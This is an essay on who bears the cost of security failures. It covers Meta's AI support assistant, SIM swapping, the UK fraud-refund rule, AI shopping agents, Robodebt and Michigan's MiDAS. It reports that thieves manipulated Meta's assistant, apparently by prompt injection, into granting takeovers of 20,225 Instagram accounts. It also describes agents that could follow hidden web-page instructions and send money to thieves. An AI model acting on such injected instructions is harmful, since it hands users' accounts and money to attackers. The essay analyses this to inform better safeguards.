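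Nobody appears to have sued Meta over the assistant so far, and no US regulator appears to have penalised it. Isgur's case could still affect future victims. She lost her Facebook account in June 2023 and says Meta gave her no way to recover it. In January 2026 Judge William Orrick rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service definitively ruled out the claims, but dismissed them with permission to add more detail (MLex, 2026). In July he indicated that the revised claims were likely to go forward (Yuan, 2026).

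### Would a person have stopped the thefts?

There is less evidence than it might seem that Meta replaced staff with a chatbot and that this led to the Instagram takeovers. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report on the takeovers, said the case showed the "extreme risk" of offloading support to AI.

Meta's March statement that it would rely less on outside vendors was about content enforcement, the work of finding and removing posts that break its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) also describes it that way. Reuters, Whittaker and The Decoder mention that Meta had recently cut thousands of jobs, but none reports that any of those employees used to check password resets. Reuters says Meta introduced the assistant because users had long been unable to get human support, so for many of them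 it probably replaced an online form or an unanswered message.

Isgur blames the rise in account takeovers on Meta's layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023. The attorneys general, whose figures Isgur's complaint uses, noted the timing but wrote that they could not be completely certain of a connection. Takeover complaints rose by 740% in Vermont and 256% in Illinois from 2022 to 2023, but this may be because thieves became more active.

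A fixed software rule would have stopped the thefts by comparing the address the requester gave with the one on the account and refusing the request if they differed. Such a rule costs almost nothing and works equally well however many requests there are. Meta said it would fix this step before relaunching the tool. Experts who spoke to Reuters described the attack differently, as a kind of prompt injection, in which someone writes input that gets an AI model to do what it should not. A rule outside the model would work under either explanation, because messages to the model can't change whether the two addresses match. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift said, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

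The rule would not have helped Isgur. The thief had already changed the email address and phone number on her account, so a link sent to the address on file would have gone to him. Once a thief has changed the contact details, a system that relies only on them protects him instead of the owner. Meta could instead use the address from a month earlier, and hold the change for a day while it writes to both addresses. This would resolve many cases, but not those where the owner has lost access to the old address or the thief controls it too.

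A person would be most useful in those remaining cases. They could look at the account's history, ask the claimant for documents and judge which of two people is lying. Spending half an hour on each of the 20,225 accounts would cost about $364,000 at $36 an hour, the rate used for the $3 review in the payment example. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Jane Wong, a security researcher, got her account back in 5 to 10 minutes, but she used to work at Meta and may not be typical.

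Meta's assistant could have answered in five seconds and still checked the address, so its speed doesn't excuse the thefts. Even without that check, the assistant may have done more good than harm. If it saved a million people an hour each, and an hour is worth $20, they gained $20 million. If each stolen account cost its owner $500, the owners lost about $10 million.

### The help desk that gave out passwords

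Clorox's 2025 lawsuit against Cognizant is a reason not to assume that a person would have been safer. If Clorox is right that Cognizant's staff skipped the verification tool and gave a caller passwords, the software was the stronger check and the thief got around it by talking to a person. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI support bots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick.

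If a help-desk contractor saves $3 by skipping a five-minute check, it keeps that $3 on every call, while a break-in costs it nothing unless its client can make it pay. Clorox's claimed damages of $380 million would pay for about 127 million such checks, so the contractor and Clorox together would gain from checking even if it prevented only one such intrusion in 100 million calls. The contractor alone would gain only if it expected to bear much of the loss.

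Unlike an Instagram user, Clorox could negotiate its contract. A company that buys help-desk services can write the checks into the contract, make the contractor liable for skipping them, and test whether staff comply. For example, someone could call the desk 100 times posing as an employee who has forgotten her password. If staff gave out passwords on even one call in twenty, these calls would have a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. Cognizant's defence is that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of services, which is partly an argument about how the two companies had divided the risk.

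Even if Clorox recovers every dollar it claims, the shops that ran short of its products get nothing from the settlement.

### Why thieves like automated channels

Suppose a thief spends 20 minutes on each call to a human help desk and succeeds once in five calls. Each stolen account takes him 100 minutes, or $50 of work at $30 an hour. An ordinary account sells for $50 to $75, so he makes little or nothing on it and saves his effort for valuable targets. If he finds a weakness in an automated system and needs only a minute per account, his cost drops to 50 cents, and nearly every account on the service becomes worth stealing.

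The Instagram thefts averaged about 460 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May. Thieves working by telephone, at 100 minutes per account, would have needed about 96 people on eight-hour shifts to match that rate. Phone calls also attract attention, because a worker who gets three strange calls in one morning may mention them to a colleague. Software detects a pattern only if someone has programmed it to look for one.

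A weakness in software is also easier to share. A caller who fools one help-desk worker may get a more careful one the next day, but a bug in code that handles every request works on every account until the company fixes it, so anyone can use written instructions for exploiting it. Instructions for the Instagram attack were circulating on Telegram by May 31. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters, "Now, we are seeing agents being targeted by scams."

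The same uniformity helps a company respond once it knows about the problem. A company could not retrain thousands of help-desk workers in a day, but Meta says it disabled the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the thefts.

The damage therefore depends heavily on how long the company takes to notice. If the thefts came at a steady rate, Meta would have prevented about 17,000 of the 20,225 by finding them after a week. The real number would probably be different, because thefts may have surged once the instructions spread. A cap on hourly resets sent to addresses new to their accounts would also have reduced the losses and alerted Meta to a sudden rise.

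Meta already had technology that might have helped. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that, in early tests, prevented an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless by itself to a human reviewer. Meta presented the system as part of content enforcement and didn't say whether it would also monitor the support assistant's actions. If it had, it would have been a useful second automated check, because it looks at different evidence from the first.

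### Phone numbers that open bank accounts

Two-factor authentication often uses a code that the service sends by text message. According to Krebs on Security, even this, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. But a texted code is only as safe as the phone number, which a mobile carrier controls.

In phone-number hijacking, also called SIM swapping, a thief poses as a carrier's customer and gets the carrier to move her number to a SIM, the card or built-in chip that connects a phone to the network, in his own phone. Carriers routinely make this change for customers who lose their phones or buy new ones. Her phone loses its connection, and he starts receiving her calls and texts. He can then ask her bank to reset her password, enter the code the bank sends, and transfer her money. The bank has followed its procedure, but a shop assistant or call-centre worker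 at another company has in effect done its identity check, without being paid for it or knowing that a bank account depended on it.

Suppose a carrier moves a million phone numbers a year, and 100 of these moves are for thieves who steal $10,000 each. The thefts average $1 per move. A better identity check costs 50 cents per move and stops 80% of the thieves, so it prevents 80 cents of harm and is worth having. But the carrier doesn't pay for the stolen money. If it loses $500 in future profit from each victim who leaves, the better check saves it only 4 cents per move, so it keeps the weak one. The carrier may also worry that a stricter check would prevent customers who really have lost their phones from getting their numbers back. This is a real concern, since a person without her number may be unable to work or reach her doctor.

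In principle, banks could pay the carrier for a better check. If they had to bear the losses from theft, they would gain at any price between 50 and 80 cents. But each bank would prefer that another pay, because the better check would protect every bank's customers. Arranging a deal among hundreds of banks and every carrier would also be expensive.

The two-company model gives less reason for optimism here, because the dependence runs mostly one way. A weak check at the carrier exposes the bank, but the carrier loses almost nothing if the bank's own checks are weak. In the model, company B gained a reason to install a proper check once A had done so, whereas the carrier gains no such reason when the bank improves its security.

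The bank can still reduce its dependence on the carrier by approving payments through an app tied to a particular phone or through a physical security key, and by delaying large transfers after a customer's number moves to a new SIM. These measures cost money and annoy some customers. A bank has little reason to adopt them unless it must refund the customer for a loss that began with the carrier's mistake.

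## What happens when banks must repay the victims

If firms neglect harm they don't pay for, making them pay should make them more careful. Banking is a good place to test this because countries have different rules about who bears the loss when a thief takes a customer's money, and some have changed their rules.

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper on information security compared how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, her bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the bank won unless the customer could prove it wrong, which was almost impossible. Complaining could even lead to prosecution. In 1994 a British court convicted John Munden, a police officer, of attempted fraud after he disputed withdrawals from his account. An appeal court cleared him two years later.

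According to Anderson, the European banks grew careless and then suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. One plausible reason is that a bank that pays for disputed withdrawals has to find out how thieves get in, while a bank that can blame the customer gains more from evidence that its system is secure. But this comparison covers only a handful of countries, which differed in many other ways.

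### The British refund rule

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a thief tricks the victim into sending the payment herself. He may pose as her bank, sell her something that doesn't exist or court her online for months. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the country's Payment Systems Regulator.

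Many major banks then followed a voluntary refund code. Its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, and other firms refunded 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, although the thief needed an account there to collect it.

A rule requiring firms to repay victims took effect on 7 October 2024. It covers transfers within the UK over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system. The Bank of England set similar requirements for CHAPS, which carries large payments. The sending firm refunds the customer and collects half the money from the receiving firm.

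| Feature | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and small charities |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving firms, half each |
| Deadline | Five business days, with some exceptions |
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | The sending firm may deduct up to £100 |
| Customer's care | The firm may refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring warnings |
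| Vulnerable customers | The firm must waive the excess and the test of care if the vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect herself |
| Not covered | Payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with sellers |

The rule raised some firms' share of the loss and lowered others'. Take a scam that costs the victim £1,000, and ignore the exceptions. The sending and receiving firms now pay £500 each. Before the rule, a receiving firm paid nothing, a sending firm outside the code paid £170 on average, and a sending bank that belonged to the code paid £680. If the loss share drives behaviour, receiving firms and firms outside the code should have changed their behaviour the most.

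### What happened to fraud

Frontier Economics gathered data from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It counted each scam in the month when the money left the account, because victims may not realise for months that they were scammed. To make recent months comparable with earlier ones, it included only losses that victims reported within six months. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, and treated the nine months in between, when firms were already preparing, as a separate period.

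Losses were about 21% lower after adjusting for a summer peak, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. With an average of 1.7 payments per scam, that comes to nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. The fall in numbers may not last, though. By June 2025 victims were making 44,600 scam payments a month, more than at the 2023 peak. Most were small payments for goods that never arrived or fees for promised rewards.

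The study had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Around the same time, more firms also began checking whether a payee's name matched the account, and three weeks after the rule took effect, a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

The best substitute for a control group is a comparison between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. All ten firms' share of the losses had risen from zero to half, but those with the most fraud had the most to lose. Part of the difference is probably chance, since a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

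The results look less favourable when scams are dated by when the bank closed the claim. On that measure, used by the banks' trade body, UK Finance, losses excluding investment scams were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Frontier Economics attributes the difference between the two measures to delays in reporting, especially for investment scams. Because the 21% figure excludes those scams, delay explains less of the rise. Some of it may reflect the surge in small scams in the summer of 2025. The Payment Systems Regulator announced that the number of scams had fallen "due to the policy", but the evaluation could not establish how much of the fall the rule had caused.

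The improvement in refunds is clearer. Firms refunded 54% of all APP losses before the rule and 65% afterwards, according to the regulator, including 97% of claims within the rule's scope. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reported in its July dashboard that firms had refunded £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money in eligible claims. The 88% is lower than the 97% partly because it counts money that firms need not refund, such as losses above the cap. Of 438,300 claims, 301,500 were eligible. Firms paid £72.6 million in refunds in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far.

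Customers still get very different treatment depending on where they bank. Refunds ranged from 21% to 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of this. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had taken too little care, while others never used that exception. The regulator plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms more consistent.

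### Did liability pay for human review?

In the payment example, the $3 review pays for itself only if the firm bears more than 62.5% of the loss. Under a 50:50 split, a review saves each bank only $2.40, so neither gains from reviewing every payment, even though together they would. On the riskiest tenth of payments, however, a review prevents $38.40 of harm, which saves each bank $19.20, far more than the review costs. This kind of liability should therefore lead banks to use software to find suspicious payments and people to review them.

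What the firms reported fits this prediction. Of the 23 that described what they had done since April 2023, 20 had improved their in-house monitoring of outgoing payments and about 15 had changed their warnings to customers. About 12 were intervening or talking to customers more, about eight had set up a team or hired staff, and eight had started holding risky payments. Frontier Economics sorted the answers into these categories and calls the counts illustrative. One bank described 33 AI models that help pick out payments for its staff to discuss with customers.

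The most direct evidence that liability led firms to invest in fraud controls comes from one firm outside the old code. It expected the rule to raise its losses from a relatively small amount to as much as £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm added machine-learning models, clearer warnings and a way to hold payments while it investigated them. It called its new liability "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

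In 2025, another firm outside the code roughly tripled the weekly alerts it sent to its fraud investigators. The value of the fraud it prevented nearly tripled too, rising by 193%. The extra alerts therefore prevented almost as much fraud per alert as the old ones, which suggests the firm had been reviewing too few payments.

The best example of extra spending on people is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. A large bank spent £3.6 million on a larger and more senior fraud team because it found that alerts worked best when someone could speak to the customer before the payment went through. It now detects 53% of the value of attempted scams before the money leaves, up from about 37% in 2021. But the bank was already refunding customers under the voluntary code, and it said its efforts were "not something we've done in reaction to this policy".

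Unlike staff who check identity, these employees deal with a genuine customer who wants to pay, and they have to persuade her that she has been deceived. In a romance or investment scam this can take several calls, some lasting hours, and some victims still refuse to believe it. Software can help by giving the customer evidence. One bank's app shows her whether a caller is really from the bank. After the bank introduced this feature and new detection rules, reports of scams by people posing as its staff fell by more than 70%.

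Small scams rarely justify the cost of a call. Suppose a ten-minute call costs £5, one call in 50 reaches someone who is being scammed, and half of those people change their minds. The bank then spends £500 for each scam it stops. The average scam takes about £1,270, and the bank's half of that is £635, so the calls save it slightly more than they cost. On a £200 scam, the bank's half is only £100, so the calls lose money. If the bank deducts a £100 excess, a £60 scam costs it nothing. One firm described prevention of small one-off scams as "almost non-existent", and the recent growth in scams has been in low-value ones.

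### Costs, friction and displaced fraud

Firms paid about the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year. Prevention made up £31 million to £42 million of this, and the rest went on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. Most firms could absorb the cost, but for one firm, the increase in refunds alone equalled 2.6% of revenue.

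| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Scams that victims have yet to report, if these fell equally | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds don't appear in the table because they only move losses from victims to banks.

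The rule does not cover payments abroad, which gives thieves a reason to use foreign accounts. After several stable years, consumers' losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought thieves were at least partly moving to other channels. Losses to scams through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. But these had been rising since early 2023, and the 21% figure already includes many of them.

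Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger than its estimate, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule as more people paid online and criminals used AI. Annual growth of 5% would add about £17 million to the benefit for each year. But UK losses had fallen by about 5% from 2022 to 2023, before the rule, so such growth is uncertain. The study also estimates that 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional effects. If avoiding these effects is worth £500 to each person, that adds another £15 million.

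Stronger controls also delay or block honest payments. Frontier Economics found signs of more friction, mostly for payments and customers that banks considered risky, but little evidence of serious harm. It did not put a value on the friction. Before the rule, the regulator had estimated that friction and delay would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting this from the main estimate would give a net result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million. Some banks also freeze entire accounts through which stolen money has passed, even if they think the account holder passed it on unknowingly, and a mistaken freeze can leave someone unable to pay rent.

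### Have customers become careless?

Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would create moral hazard. One told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer had any incentive to check the seller.

So far there is little sign that repayment has made customers less careful. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and repeat claims, which were already rising before the rule, did not rise faster after it. But the rejection rate is weak evidence, because nobody recorded it before the rule and banks say it is hard to reject claims on these grounds even when they think the customer was careless.

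Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. Low awareness probably explains some of the good result, since people can't rely on a refund they don't know about. Carelessness could grow as more people learn about the rule. Of people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident they would get their money back if they were deceived again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. But a refund doesn't remove the shame and distress of being deceived, so most people still have a reason to be careful.

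False claims may be a bigger problem. Suspected cases of customers inventing a fraud rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, though their value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. A few medium and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Confirmed cases make up 0.5% of claims by value, but a bank with five days to decide may pay a claim it suspects is false.

### An expensive refund scheme?

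Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* reported the industry's main objection in February 2026, before the evaluation came out. Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, said the rule had helped victims but not reduced fraud, and criminals still kept the money while banks covered the cost.

The evaluation contradicts part of this. The refund bill stayed the same, measured fraud fell, and most of the banks' extra spending went on prevention. If the rule had only moved losses from victims to banks, the refund bill would have risen and fraud would not have changed. Krupena is right that criminals keep most of what they steal, since sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

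Her other complaint, that nobody is stopping fraud at its source, is harder to answer. By number, 69% of APP scams start on online platforms and another 12% start with calls and texts. By value, the shares are 30% and 31%. The platforms and phone companies pay none of the refunds, so a platform that removes a fake advertisement loses the fee while the banks save money. This is the same security externality that the rule was meant to reduce among banks.

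### Where other countries draw the line

US law generally requires banks to refund stolen payments, but not payments that customers were tricked into making. Suppose a thief uses one customer's stolen password to take $4,000, and persuades another customer to send him $4,000 herself. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, the first payment is unauthorised. The bank must refund it, usually minus $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days. The second customer authorised her payment, so the bank generally owes her nothing. A US bank therefore has a much stronger reason to secure its login page than to question a customer who has logged in correctly.

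The dispute over this line centred on Zelle, a payment network owned by seven large US banks. Since 2023 Zelle has required its member banks to refund some victims of impostors, though the law does not. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued Zelle's operator and three of the banks, alleging that their customers had lost more than $870 million through the network over seven years. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, and New York's attorney general sued the operator that August.

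| Place | A thief makes the payment | The customer is deceived into making it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank refunds most of it if the customer reports it promptly | Generally no duty to refund |
| United Kingdom | The bank usually refunds all but £35 | Both banks share a refund of up to £85,000 |
| European Union | The bank usually refunds all but €50 | Under a deal reached in November 2025, the bank refunds victims of thieves who posed as the bank |
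| Singapore | In phishing cases, the bank pays if it failed in a listed duty; if not, the phone company pays if it failed in one | Outside the shared-responsibility framework |
| Australia | Under an industry code, the bank usually refunds a customer who was not at fault | Under a 2025 law, banks, phone companies and platforms may owe compensation if they failed in their duties |

Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, lists the safeguards a bank must provide, such as a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can approve risky actions and a way for customers to freeze their accounts at once. A bank that has done everything on the list bears none of the loss, so it has little financial reason to add another safeguard, however cheap. Under the British rule, a bank bears half of the loss whatever it has done, so it still has a reason to look for better safeguards,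 but it also pays for scams it could not have stopped.

Australia and the EU also try to hold the companies where scams begin responsible. Under the EU deal, a platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it must compensate the bank for refunding the victim. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports, but not to look for unreported fraud.

### When the customer's software pays

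All these rules assume that either the customer or a thief made the payment. AI agents that shop and pay for their users don't fit easily into either category. Suppose a user asks her agent to buy one concert ticket for less than $100. The agent could misread the request and buy ten, buy a ticket from a fake shop, or follow hidden instructions on a web page and send the money to a thief.

In the US, if a customer gives a relative her card and the relative spends more than she allowed, the official commentary on Regulation E makes her fully liable until she tells the bank to stop honouring the relative's payments. A bank could argue that the same rule covers a customer who gave an AI agent her password, in which case she would have to pay for the ten tickets. A court might reject the comparison because an AI agent is not legally a person.

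Cases of deception are even harder. If a thief tricks the agent into revealing the password and makes the payment himself, the customer has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. If he tricks the agent into making the payment, it looks more like an authorised one. Her refund could therefore depend on which trick the thief used, even though she loses the same amount either way.

The British rule applies when a thief deceives "a consumer into transferring funds". If the thief deceives only the consumer's software agent, it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving a consumer. The rule doesn't cover card payments or mistakes the agent makes without any fraud.

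Six banks warned about AI shopping agents in September 2026: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they said that the technology was advancing faster than consumer protections and that customers did not know whom to turn to if something went wrong. They also said that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. They have a financial interest in the issue, since they could end up paying for mistakes made by other companies' software.

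Customers began using AI agents in their bank accounts without waiting for new rules. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* described an Axios report that major US banks had detected outside agents working in customers' accounts. In many cases the customer had given the agent her username and password, against the bank's terms. The bank then sees a correct login and may be unable to tell whether it came from the customer, her agent or a thief.

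US banks responded by putting the risk on customers. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms treat an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several other large banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reported that major banks were making customers fully liable for their assistants' wrong transfers. The terms may protect the banks less than they seem to, because federal law does not let customers sign away their right to a refund for an unauthorised payment. California is examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

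The banks have a reasonable case against repaying customers when the agent misunderstood. A bank can see that someone bought ten tickets, but it doesn't know that the customer asked for one. Making it pay would give it a reason to block all agents, including careful ones. The banks' case is weaker when a payment would look suspicious whoever made it, such as $4,000 to an account opened yesterday. A bank has less reason to stop such a payment if it owes nothing for payments made by agents.

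The card networks have started by identifying agents and limiting their purchases. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme in which an approved agent pays with a token, a stand-in for the card number, under controls that the cardholder sets. A $100 limit would have stopped the agent from buying ten tickets at $90 each, but not from buying one ticket for the wrong night. The buyer could hardly call that purchase fraud, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

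The agent's developer could prevent that mistake most cheaply by having the agent show the user the date and price before it pays. If she takes ten seconds to look and values her time at $20 an hour, the check costs her about 6 cents. If one ticket in 200 would otherwise be wrong, at a cost of $90, and she notices 60% of the mistakes, the check saves her an average of 27 cents per ticket. But users may prefer an agent that doesn't interrupt them, and the developer loses nothing on a wrong ticket unless a law or contract makes it pay.

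## Automated refusals and accusations

When a bank lets a thief take a customer's money, it approves something it should have refused. Insurers and public agencies can also make the opposite mistake, and refuse or accuse someone who has done nothing wrong. That person usually can't go to a competitor. An unemployed worker in Michigan can't claim benefits from Ohio instead, and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a nursing home can't switch insurers that week, though she can appeal.

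### What appeals cost the decider

On appeal, a person reviews the case after the decision has taken effect, and only if somebody objects. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $5,000 each, 10% of the claimants appeal, and 80% of those win. Appeals correct 80 of the 1,000 errors, or 8%, so the insurer pays $400,000 and keeps $4.6 million.

| Share who appeal | Appeals won | Insurer repays | Insurer keeps |
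|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | $40,000 | $4.96 million |
| 10% | 80 | $400,000 | $4.6 million |
| 50% | 400 | $2 million | $3 million |
| 100% | 800 | $4 million | $1 million |

The 10% and 80% are close to real figures. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, examined Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. It found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that plans refused in 2023, and that the plans reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the second figure can't be applied to all refusals.

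Unlike the reviewer in the payment example, who saved the firm a little money whenever she caught an error, a reviewer here costs the insurer money. If handling an appeal costs $500, a wrongful refusal costs the insurer an average of $450, made up of $400 in repayments and $50 in handling. Paying the claim properly costs $5,000, so the insurer is $4,550 worse off each time its reviewer catches a mistake, before counting her pay.

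The insurer also loses little when it loses an appeal, since it pays only what it already owed. To remove the gain from wrongful refusals when 10% of claimants appeal, a law would have to add a penalty of about $57,000 for each appeal the insurer lost. If half of claimants appealed, about $6,900 would be enough.

The insurer also gains from making appeals slow. Suppose an extra form and a two-month wait cut the appeal rate from 10% to 5%. The insurer saves $200,000 in repayments and $25,000 in handling. It also earns interest on the money it holds back, but even a full year's interest on $400,000 at 5% is only $20,000, so most of the gain comes from people giving up. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a manager who cuts the budget of a busy appeals office will get the same result and may see it only as a saving.

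Someone with an 80% chance of winning $5,000 has good reason to appeal. Many people who don't are presumably too ill or too busy, don't understand the notice, or assume the insurer must be right. Even someone certain to win a $50 claim may not want to spend three hours appealing. Errors over small amounts can therefore go uncorrected for a long time, even when they affect many people.

Appeals do use staff time well. The claimant often has evidence that the decider lacks and a strong reason to produce it. If the 1,000 mistakes were among 10,000 refusals, reviewing every refusal at $20 would cost $200,000, while handling 100 appeals costs $50,000. An appeal can be a good substitute for an earlier check if the notice reaches the claimant, the process is easy and the wait does little damage. It can also expose a rule that is wrong for everyone, but the decider then has to correct the cases of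 people who never appealed.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government approved a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the saving was to come from recovering old overpayments, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. It had 866,857 discrepancies for three financial years, and its staff had already reviewed about 20,000 of them a year. For each review, staff examined the file, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, used legal powers to get information from the employer. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later found that removing most of this work was "critical to achieving the predicted savings" (quoted in Self Employed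 Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

Under the new process, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, or the system didn't accept her explanation, the software divided her annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as her actual earnings for each fortnight.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Assuming for simplicity that her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, the department would bill her for A$6,500 that she did not owe, and could add a 10% penalty.

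Income averaging works for someone with a steady wage. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who advised the Royal Commission explained that it is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially inaccurate for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Before robodebt, staff could tell when averaging made no sense, and they used it only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

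The department had several warnings. Its pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 nevertheless promised "no change to how income is assessed" and did not mention averaging. A staff member told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. She also said that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied.

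Outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the system met legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. Robodebt was therefore partly a case of people hiding what they knew, and having a person review each file could not have prevented that. But reviewers who keep seeing the same mistake are the people most likely to report a bad rule, and the scheme was designed to use as few reviewers as possible.

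The averaging continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it did not comply with the law. In the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme.

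The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid about A$112 million in 2022 to settle a class action. After seeing further evidence, the lead applicants came to believe that this settlement had not been fair and reasonable, according to a Federal Court of Australia notice (2025). Their appeal led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in 2025.

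The court approved the robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million for victims, up to A$60 million for administering the settlement and A$13.5 million for legal costs. About 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, an average of A$3,800 each. People who chose a fixed payment should be paid between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after robodebt began.

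### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under heavy financial pressure when it planned its new computer system, MiDAS. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MiDAS cost $44.4 million. It was meant to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Replacing 400 workers would save $28 million a year, assuming each cost the agency $70,000.

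MiDAS began operating in October 2013. The opinion in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how a fraud case worked:

1. The software found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and her employer's, and sent her a questionnaire.
2. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded that she had intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
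3. The system sent notices demanding the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times that amount.
4. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, but the software could not assess intent and treated a failure to respond as proof. Many of the claims were years old, and Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent decisions to out-of-date addresses and still regarded them as final after 30 days. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran who had received $8,946 in benefits, got a bill for another $43,846 in penalties.

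CSG, a consultancy the agency had hired, suggested that the system only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency chose to do without a reviewer. CSG's proposal still favoured the system's decisions, because an examiner who disagreed with one would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It recommended spreading earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the claimant provided good information, the shortcut that failed in Australia.

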